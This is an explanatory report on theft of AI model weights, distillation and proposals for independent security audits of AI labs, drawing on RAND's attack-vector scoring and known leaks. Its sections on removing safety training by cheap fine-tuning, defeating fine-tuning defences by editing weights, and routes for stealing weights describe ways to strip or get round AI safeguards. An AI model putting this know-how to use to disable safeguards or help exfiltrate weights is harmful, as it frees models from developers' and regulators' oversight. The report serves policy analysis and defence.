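# Independent security audits of AI labs and the spread of stolen AI models

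## What is model theft, and what does a security audit add?

Model theft is the unauthorised copying of an AI model's weights, either by outsiders who break into a company's systems or by insiders who have access to them. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computer chips can run the model. A security audit is an independent check of how well a company guards its models' weights. The auditor uses evidence that the public cannot see to compare the company's security with a standard and with the company's own claims. Several researchers have proposed such audits for AI labs, meaning the companies that train models at or near the frontier of capability. They worry that people who run a stolen model are not bound by the rules that apply to its developer.

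### Why a model fits in a file

A modern AI model is a large network of simple units that pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. At the start of training the weights are useless. The model makes a guess, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, say that the first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

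Most of that money pays for finding the right numbers, which a computer can then store like any others. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, also put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. This size helps defenders somewhat, because terabytes leaving a data centre are easier to notice than a stolen document.

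A thief would want a model's weights because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about every 750 words. Besides the weights and some chips, a thief needs only the architecture, the plan of how the model's units connect, and RAND thought a thief might work that out from the weights.

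Leading American labs mostly keep their models' weights private. Customers send requests over the internet to the lab's computers and receive answers, without ever holding the model. With a closed model like this, the lab can log requests, refuse some of them, ban an account or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the weights. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 that it would release the weights of its Kimi K3, Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations would be able to host and modify the model themselves. In November, the company published the weights of a newer flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

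An open-weight model can't meaningfully be stolen because anyone can already download it, and RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of one. A closed model becomes just as available if a thief publishes its weights. If the thief keeps them secret instead, only one outside group has the model, and the developer may not know about the theft.

### Three things people call stealing a model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model with all its abilities. Some of the lab's safeguards are filters and account checks that run on its own servers, so the stolen copy lacks them. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the lab has trained the model to refuse certain requests. The thief copies these too, but they offer little protection. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes how a thief could remove them and redistribute an unconstrained version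 at scale.

Distillation copies some of a model's ability without taking its file. The distiller puts questions to a strong model, collects its answers, and trains another model on them. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, although they had to start from an existing model. Distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art. Because a distiller needs only customer access, securing the file doesn't prevent it, and labs have to monitor what customers do instead. One serious objection to the whole proposal is that distillation may make securing the file pointless, which belongs with the question of how theft affects AI rules.

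People also use "model theft" to mean taking a lab's research secrets (its architectures, training methods and code). A thief who has only the secrets must still pay for chips and data to train a model, but the secrets may help to build the next model as well as the current one. They are also harder to guard than weights. RAND observed that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many employees need to know it. Few employees need to read the full weights, because the lab can let them use the model through an interface that resists copying.

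In this report, "model theft" means copying a model's weights, partly because a thief can use them immediately. Weights are also a large file kept in a limited number of places, so a lab can guard them and an outsider can inspect them, which is much harder to do with ideas.

### What each kind of check shows

Suppose a lab announces that no employee acting alone can copy the weights of its newest model. An outsider could look for several kinds of evidence for this claim, but people use the terms for that evidence loosely.

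*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. In practice, most outside work on AI measures models. Our outsider might learn from such an evaluation that the new model finds flaws in software as well as a professional does. That would be a good reason to care who has the weights, but it would not be evidence about the announcement.

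Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. A verifier might try to export the weights using one employee's credentials, confirm that the system blocks the attempt, and check the logs to see that it blocks everyone else too. The verifier then knows that the lab told the truth about this one control. The value of that knowledge depends on the claim, which the lab chose. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before releasing a system, a claim that may well pass verification.

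A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in, usually within an agreed scope. If hired testers spend a month trying to reach the weights and fail, the result is encouraging but limited evidence of security. As Brundage and colleagues explain, testers who get in easily show that real attackers of similar skill could do the same, while testers who fail don't show that a stronger attacker would also fail. An intelligence service, for example, could keep trying for longer than a month. The testers also report to the lab, which has good reason not to publish vulnerabilities it hasn't fixed.

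In certification, a recognised body checks the lab against a published standard and issues a certificate. The best-known examples come from consumer goods. The safety mark of the testing company UL appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. A certificate is useful because it is public and easy to understand, but outsiders learn only that the lab met the standard when it was checked. If the standard covers passwords, staff training and incident reporting, a lab can meet it and still be unable to stop a foreign state from stealing its models.

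An audit can draw on all of these. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. For the lab in the example, an auditor would read the access logs and interview the engineers, and might bring in penetration testers. A good auditor would also ask where else the weights are stored, because the announcement might be true of the main storage system but not of a backup, or of a copy that a research team made for an experiment. Verifying one control or running a narrow penetration test can easily miss these copies.

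An audit therefore adds a judgement about the lab's security as a whole, from someone who has seen the confidential evidence. The lab cannot publish that evidence itself, because a detailed account of its defences would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, and in some cases a regulator, receive the full report, and that the public receive a summary. The summary would state how much confidence the findings deserve, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

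With an audit, the outsider has to trust the auditor instead of the lab, and auditors can be wrong. Brundage and colleagues concede that financial audits, their main model, have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

### How the proposal took shape

The worry about theft came several years before the idea of audits. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states and others to attack leading AI projects with growing skill. If the attacks succeeded, malicious or careless people might steal a transformative AI system and be the first to deploy it. Theft could also worsen races between projects and leave too little time for safety research.

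Zabel and Muehlhauser's post mentions auditing only once, in a list of tasks for security staff. They were more concerned that there was hardly anyone to do this work. Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert since February 2018 and had not found one. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on catastrophic risk had room for between 3 and 15 such experts at the time, and that demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years.

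In 2022 a member of Anthropic's security team and a researcher in AI governance took the argument further. They considered ordinary criminals a difficult but manageable threat to an AI project, and state attackers an extremely difficult one, because building a modern model takes so many people, laptops and cloud services. They urged labs to invest in their own security but did not call for anyone to check it.

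The idea of a legal requirement came up in April 2023, when Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, suggested that the United States demand extra-stringent protection for frontier models, covering computer systems, buildings and personnel, and starting during training. An independent auditor appears in the same list, but under a different item, on testing models for safety. Muehlhauser also thought that the security requirement would be hard to implement unless developers needed a licence, since otherwise the government would have a poor view of who was building what. (Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board at the time, and wrote in a personal capacity.)

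In November 2023, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, named "security audits" as one of five kinds of audit in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. Security auditors would check compliance with standards, attempt break-ins, and assess whether people had more access than they needed and whether the lab had a workable plan for incidents. Apollo suggested that cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies might do this best, and held that the highest grade of security would need government involvement.

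This did not settle what standard auditors should measure a lab against. Ordinary corporate standards are not designed to stop the best-resourced states, and each lab had its own view of which attackers to plan for. In 2024, after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies, RAND proposed a common scale of five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top operations of the most capable states. RAND argued for a shared scale because one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company.

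In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest version of the proposal, calling for audits of frontier AI companies in general. They want auditors to cover four categories of risk, one of which is information security, including theft of models and data. They insist that auditors examine the whole company as well as its products. This seems clearly right for model theft, because a thief can copy a model that the lab has never released.

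### The chain of reasoning

The case for security audits as a remedy for stolen models comes down to four claims:

1. Theft defeats rules. Whoever runs a stolen model escapes the restrictions that bind its developer.
2. Standards can prevent theft. A lab that meets a demanding enough standard can keep its weights from the thieves who matter.
3. Audits can show whether a lab meets the standard.
4. Someone acts on the result, so that a lab with poor security has to improve it or pay a price.

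The last three claims are familiar from other kinds of regulation. Brundage and colleagues say that AI safety and security need standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. A RAND study of compliance regimes for AI security lists security requirements, verification and enforcement among their elements. The first claim gets less attention, though the case for imposing security requirements and audits on labs depends on it. If anyone could soon download an equally capable model for free, securing the original would protect the developer's investment but do little for the public.

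Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true, so the following sections test them in turn. There may be no affordable security standard that stops the best intelligence services from stealing a model. A lab that wants to deceive its auditors may be able to do so. And an accurate, damning report changes nothing if it is ignored, which is why Apollo Research argued that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them.

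Security standards and audits can help even if they don't prevent every theft. A standard that stops criminal gangs but not states still reduces the number of possible thieves. An audit that catches carelessness but not fraud still addresses what may be the more common problem. A regulator could reasonably want such audits, provided nobody mistakes them for proof that the weights are safe.

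## Why does a stolen model make AI rules hard to enforce?

Most rules about AI models bind the company that made the model, and they work because that company controls who can use it. Such rules can take effect quickly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, demanding that it get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

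On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government directing it to suspend access to Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. It did so under protest because it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

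One letter could do this because Anthropic, or a cloud company under contract to it, controlled every computer running the two models. If someone had stolen a copy of the weights a week earlier, the department would have had nobody to write to about that copy.

Lawmakers rely on a model's developer, which has an address and assets, to carry out rules about the model. The developer does this by deciding who may send requests to the model and which requests it answers. A thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer cannot apply the rules to that copy, even though it is still bound by them.

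### What a thief escapes

Most other controls depend on monitoring. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can find and study successful attempts to get round the safeguards. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to build malware and run phishing campaigns, with more than 20 organisations among its targets. Anthropic could see the group's plans because the group had typed them into Anthropic's product. A thief would run a stolen model on their own computers, where the developer couldn't see the requests, so investigators would have to work backwards from the victims.

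Account bans don't reliably keep out even ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it traced to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Still, a banned customer has to keep returning under new names and payment cards, which gives the lab more chances to notice, while someone who has stolen the model doesn't need an account at all.

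Some refusals depend on the lab's own servers, so a stolen copy has only the refusals trained into its weights. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a user asks Fable 5 about certain risky subjects, a weaker model answers instead.

In a staged release, a lab gives a new model, or its most dangerous abilities, to a few trusted users first. OpenAI planned to do this with its Astra model, which had reached what the company calls a "critical" level of cyber ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Someone who steals a model avoids these limits on access, and may have the model before the lab has released it to anyone.

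If a government responded to the theft of a model's weights by ordering the developer to withdraw the model, the order might do more harm than good. The developer can switch off only its own copies, so the thief would still have the model while the companies using it to defend themselves would lose it.

Rules that took effect before the theft keep some of their value. If the law made the lab test its model for dangerous abilities, the government at least knows what the thief now has. The government can also still question the lab and, if it was careless, punish it.

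### How safety training comes off

Near the end of training, labs usually reward a model for refusing harmful requests. This changes how the model responds but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples, until it stops refusing.

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot whose weights Meta had published. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that they spent under $200 on computing to do this for the version with 70 billion weights. Their technique, LoRA, keeps the cost down by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

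In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish argued that however well a lab aligns its model, the training will not stop an attacker who has the weights. Ladish runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic. Ladish's group had stripped the safeguards from Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Ladish also expected people who steal models to run and develop them less carefully than the lab would.

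Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, so that removing them would cost nearly as much as training the model again. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) repeats the judgement of Bengio and colleagues that this work is promising but hard to make robust. One method, unlearning, is meant to delete dangerous knowledge from the model. It has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and researchers have defeated leading versions by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

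*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) found that defences such as TAR and SEAM, which researchers designed to withstand fine-tuning, are vulnerable to simple attacks that directly edit the weights or the signals that pass through the model. Adding another defence to TAR made a small model of 8 billion weights relatively robust to both fine-tuning and direct edits, so the problem may not be hopeless. But a thief today should expect to get the model's abilities without its refusals. The main caveat is that these experiments used open-weight models far smaller than a frontier model, which would take more hardware and probably more skill to alter.

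*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness whenever the lab lets customers fine-tune them. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's service to compromise a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Compromising a closed model can therefore be cheap too. But because OpenAI still held the weights, it could screen the training examples, watch what customers did with the altered model, and delete it, none of which a lab can do with a stolen copy.

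### Why nobody can recall it

Whoever steals a model may pass it on to others. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms. The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *AI governance challenges part 3*, concludes from cases like this that a model's spread is irreversible. People can copy the file, store it offline and share it widely, so tracing all the copies may be practically impossible.

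A government that seizes a thief's computers can't know whether they held the only copy of the stolen model. The usual comparison with nuclear material is misleading on this point, because a thief no longer has stolen uranium once a government recovers it.

Enforcement is even harder across borders. The June order could reach users worldwide because it went through an American company. An American court has no similar power over a server in a country whose government tolerates the thief. The lab could ask foreign hosting companies to take the file down, and many would agree, but other people may have downloaded it by then.

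### What still binds a thief

A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them, unless the thief shrank the file by storing each weight less precisely. A small company could rent that many. Running thousands of copies at once, to attack many targets or to do research, takes far more chips, and a group that buys or rents on that scale is easier to spot.

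*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track where high-end chips are, monitor shipments, and use features in the chips that report their location. The proposal targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Such controls could keep a small group from running a stolen model at scale. They are much less likely to stop it from running a few copies, which may be enough for a group that wants help with one attack.

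The threat of prison can deter an employee whose home and family are within the police's jurisdiction. Sanctions can cut a company off from banks and suppliers, which matters a good deal to a firm with foreign customers. But both require the authorities to know who the thief is, and they may never identify someone who copies the weights quietly or posts them anonymously.

All of these measures are weaker against a large state, which has its own data centres, won't hand over its intelligence officers, and can retaliate against sanctions with its own. For superpowers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely instead on deterrence through the threat that rivals will sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. After a theft, the law can therefore do least about the thieves most capable of stealing a frontier model, so a government worried about them has to rely mainly on preventing the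 theft.

### If someone stole Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are a good test of the argument because the company has kept them from the general public. In April 2026 it decided against a general release of the first, Mythos Preview, because of the large increase in its abilities. The model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. According to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page on its access scheme, the company instead gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about AI, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security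 researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in some areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions, except that more organisations can now apply for Mythos. The restriction therefore consists of safeguards and vetting. Someone who stole the weights behind the public product would very probably have the restricted model too, or be able to produce it with inexpensive fine-tuning.

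Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly copies these weights. It removes any remaining refusals and uses the model to find flaws in the software its targets use. Anthropic sees no suspicious requests. Defenders keep fixing flaws in whatever order suits them, unaware that someone else is searching the same programs with the same tool. The thief can use each flaw until someone fixes it and users install the fix. If the service later loses or sells a copy, criminals can use the model too.

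If Anthropic discovers the theft, it can warn its partners and the government so they can respond faster, but it cannot switch off the copy. By contrast, Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 a group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access and had been using it continuously. By this account, they were using the model on systems that Anthropic or its vendor ran, so the company could investigate and shut them out.

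Model theft is more serious when the stolen model can help find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic published research in which Mythos Preview helped find better attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said these posed no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and aim to move their own systems to unaffected cryptography by the first half of 2027.

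Keeping such findings secret helps only while other people can't reproduce them. Someone who stole the model that made the discovery would still have to work out what to ask it and might need a lot of computing power, but would start well ahead of everyone else. The labs seem to recognize this risk, since the same statement says they have tightened security around their most capable models. These models were also unreleased, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late.

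### Could a thief get the same ability another way?

The most important objection to the argument is that preventing theft would achieve little if a thief could soon get much the same ability legally, or at least without breaking in.

Open-weight models are the obvious alternative to stolen ones. The best of them trail the best closed models by only months, and researchers say that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing its gap with the US, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Regulators have mostly tolerated open-weight models. A 2024 US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor them. If an equally capable model will be free to download in six months, even perfect security for the closed model only delays wider access to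 that capability by six months.

Advocates of stronger security should accept that limit. But a few months may be worth a lot, and a staged release is an attempt to gain them. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The warning supports both sides of this argument, since it treats the spread of these abilities as more or less inevitable and the time before it as valuable. An open release is also public, unlike a secret theft, so defenders can download the new model on the same day as attackers and see what it can do.

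Distillation is harder to dismiss. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported that month. Anthropic published figures in the same month for the campaigns that it had detected against Claude:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
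| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

These claims come from a competitor, and they give the number of exchanges, not how much ability the Chinese models gained. Even so, the volume is very large. Anthropic's own research strengthens the objection. The company found that a distilled model can help with dangerous tasks in biology or hacking even when the harvested answers contain little about either, and the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

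Theft adds to the problem of distillation mainly because it can spread the models that labs withhold. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Zhipu tried to distil the cyber abilities of Fable, but the safeguards spoiled its results, and it switched to models that it thought were less well protected. Access controls can therefore slow distillation, at least for the abilities that labs guard most closely, but they do not restrict someone who has the model file.

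Theft also gives the thief the whole model at once, without having to train it. How much this matters depends on who the thief is. A large Chinese lab already has engineers, chips and a capable model of its own, so it could distil the model instead. Stealing the weights would save it time and give it the abilities its developer withholds. The lab is also an identifiable company that is bound by Chinese law and that foreign governments can sanction. Most criminal gangs and terrorist groups can't train a competitive model, so they have to wait for an open release or get a stolen copy.

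Such a group is also poorly placed to steal a model itself. The people who would gain most from a stolen model mostly can't steal one, so they depend on a leak from someone who can. A state or a well-placed insider takes the weights, which then get out through carelessness, a sale or deliberate publication. The public case for preventing theft depends quite heavily on how likely such a leak is. A state that has stolen a valuable model has strong reasons to keep it to itself, but it has to guard the weights against the same kinds of attack that the lab failed to stop.

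Research secrets also leak, and they may be more useful than the weights to a rival with plenty of chips. This is a good reason to doubt that guarding weights would keep a rival state far behind for long. This reason is weaker for small groups, which have no data centre where they could use the secrets.

Another objection is that a stolen copy soon goes out of date, but this matters less to an attacker than to a commercial rival. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, with a version 5.1 in between, so a rival who stole the first would have been three versions behind within seven months and lost much of the benefit. An attacker only needs a model that can still defeat its targets' defences, and a hospital running old software is no safer because a better model has come out. Some uses hardly depend on having a recent model. If a stolen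 model helped its holder break the encryption on messages recorded earlier, those messages would stay readable even after everyone had moved to better cryptography. A thief who still has access to the lab's systems can also steal the next version.

### What tight security costs

Strong security would be worth having despite these objections if it didn't take money and slow research. In the 2024 talk, Ladish guessed that stopping theft by the most capable states might take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND's suggestion that the necessary research could take five years. A lab that spent this much while others didn't would fall behind. Researchers also work more slowly when they can't freely handle the models they study. In an extreme case, the June 2026 order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's own models.

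Under a common standard, the labs that have to meet it would no longer be at a disadvantage to one another, but they would still be at a disadvantage to labs abroad. The joint statement on cryptography cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a reason to choose security measures that interfere with research as little as possible. It is a weaker argument against guarding model weights, because a lab can restrict who copies the weights without restricting what its researchers study.

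Some critics worry more about power. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) complained that knowledge of the internet's weak points was becoming "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult. This becomes more true as the labs guard their models better. The June order also raises concerns about government power. The control that made it enforceable let officials shut off a product with hundreds of millions of users, without a public process and, by Anthropic's account, on thin evidence.

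Theft is a poor remedy for concentrated power because it gives the model only to whoever steals it. A government that wants to spread the benefits can require labs to give more organisations access, or fund public research, without releasing the weights. But these measures address concentrated power only if someone holds the labs and officials to account, which security makes more urgent but does not ensure.

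The remaining worry is that a rival state might strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sole possession of a vastly superhuman AI could put every other state at its owner's mercy, and that merely pursuing one might tempt rivals to act while they still can. They think sabotage would be relatively easy, and list options from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. A critic of tight security could argue that a government that can steal its rival's models knows roughly what they can do and need not fall far behind, but that if it loses that access, sabotage may look like the only option left.

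Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless want states to protect weights, mainly from rogue actors. To reassure the superpowers, they suggest clear warnings about what would trigger retaliation, and enough transparency into data centres for each side to see what the other is doing. In principle, this could reassure a rival that doesn't have the weights. No one knows whether it would, because no two states have yet been in quite this position. The danger also depends on how secure the labs become. If defences stopped only gangs and smaller states, the best intelligence services could still steal models about as easily as they can now, so the worry about a first strike applies mostly to defences at the very top of RAND's scale.

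## Who could steal a model, and what thefts and leaks are known?

The best intelligence services are the hardest thieves to stop, but a lab also has to plan for criminals, hobbyists and its own staff. RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the skill and resources behind them, and pairs each class with a security level that should stop it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same definitions for attacks on labs' research secrets:

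| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | A famous criminal gang, or a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency |
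| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state cares about most |

Each row describes a single operation, so the same state can appear in more than one. RAND thinks the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5, so which level a lab faces depends partly on how badly a state wants the lab's model. The OC4 figure is plausible, since the Washington Post reported that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The budgets also understate what states can do, because they leave out tools and networks the state has already paid for.

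RAND's OC3 category includes both criminal gangs and employees acting alone, because defending against either costs about the same. An employee acting alone has far less money and skill than a gang, but can already get into the building and the network. An attack can also involve more than one category, for example when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

### Ways to reach the weights

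RAND lists 38 methods, or "attack vectors", that could help a thief steal a model's weights. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets, mostly outside AI.

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in software |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Gets hold of a real user's password or key, often by deception |
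| Undermining access control | 4 | Defeats the encryption or the login system itself |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a neglected copy, a badly configured server or a weaker login |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits AI software, or reconstructs a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers that are off the internet |
| Physical access | 7 | Gets into a building or at a device, in the extreme case with soldiers |
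| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier's products, code or access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, threatens, deceives or plants people |

Neglected copies of data have long been a security problem. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept records on 17.5 million veterans and service members. At a lab, the equivalent might be a forgotten file left over from training.

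Suppliers can be a weak point even when they have nothing to do with computers. The attackers who stole the financial information of 110 million Target customers first broke into the retailer's heating and ventilation contractor, which had access to Target's network.

Spying through human sources is harder to defend against with technology. Cuba recruited Ana Montes because she opposed US policy in Central America, and she spied for it inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND warns that recruiters can lie about who they are and choose a cause to suit the target. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down.

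A lab can't make up for weakness in one category with strength in another. Better encryption would not have stopped Montes, who had legitimate access.

### How RAND rated the attackers

RAND asked its experts to score each vector for each class of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of how likely one operation by that class of attacker is to succeed with that vector against an average technology company with only basic security. Success means getting closer to the weights, since most thefts would need several vectors in a row. The experts gave their estimates, commented on drafts and then debated the scores in workshops.

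Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A lab can reasonably ignore these eight if it worries only about criminals, but not if it worries about states.

The scores are rough expert judgements, as RAND acknowledges. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND took a "center of mass" of their opinions instead of calculating an average. It set aside opinions that known cases contradicted. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5, where most of the evidence is secret. They disagreed especially about stockpiling many unknown software flaws at once and about reading secrets from a machine's electrical, radio or sound emissions. They agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

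The scores also date from 2024, and some are probably too low by now. RAND reported that a zero-day then sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so most were beyond an OC1 or OC2 budget. Anthropic's Mythos Preview has since found thousands of zero-days. A small group with a comparable model might manage attacks the experts thought only larger groups could carry out. Defenders can use such models too, so it isn't obvious who gains more, but a lab shouldn't be reassured by the 2024 scores for weak attackers.

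Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for research secrets, which they assessed with the help of 20 experts. The experts thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit several of them, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods work mainly because the defender makes a mistake. The experts were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning secrets gathered from people, since an employee can give away a valuable idea in conversation at a party.

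### The public record

The known cases involve people who already had access at least as often as outsiders who broke in.

**LLaMA, February to March 2023.** The person who first posted the full weights of Meta's model has not been publicly identified. Meta sent the weights to each approved researcher and relied on its terms of use to stop them sharing the weights, so nobody had to break in. If Meta had instead let the researchers use the model on its own servers, they would not have had the weights to post.

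The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's AI designs from an employee forum. The newspaper said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. It did not explain how the hacker got in, so it is hard to say which control failed, but employees were clearly discussing sensitive designs in a place less well protected than the models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and that no customer data had been stolen.

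**Microsoft, 2023.** Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data on the internet through an access token that opened up more data than they intended. The data included passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. RAND does not report that anyone stole it. The exposed data was 19 times the size of a two-terabyte model, so a file's large size alone does not keep it safe.

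**Mistral, January 2024.** An anonymous user posted a surprisingly strong model online. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the lab's older models. As with LLaMA, the lab had given outsiders the weights. The file carried a watermark, which can help trace a leak but cannot prevent it. RAND counts LLaMA, and "arguably" this model, as irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

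**Partial extraction, March 2024.** Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini used ordinary customer access to work out one small component of the weights of several OpenAI models. Outsiders have therefore obtained some of a closed model's weights without entering the lab's systems. The experts RAND consulted disagreed on whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

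**Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2026.** The best-documented theft of AI secrets is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that Ding uploaded over 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

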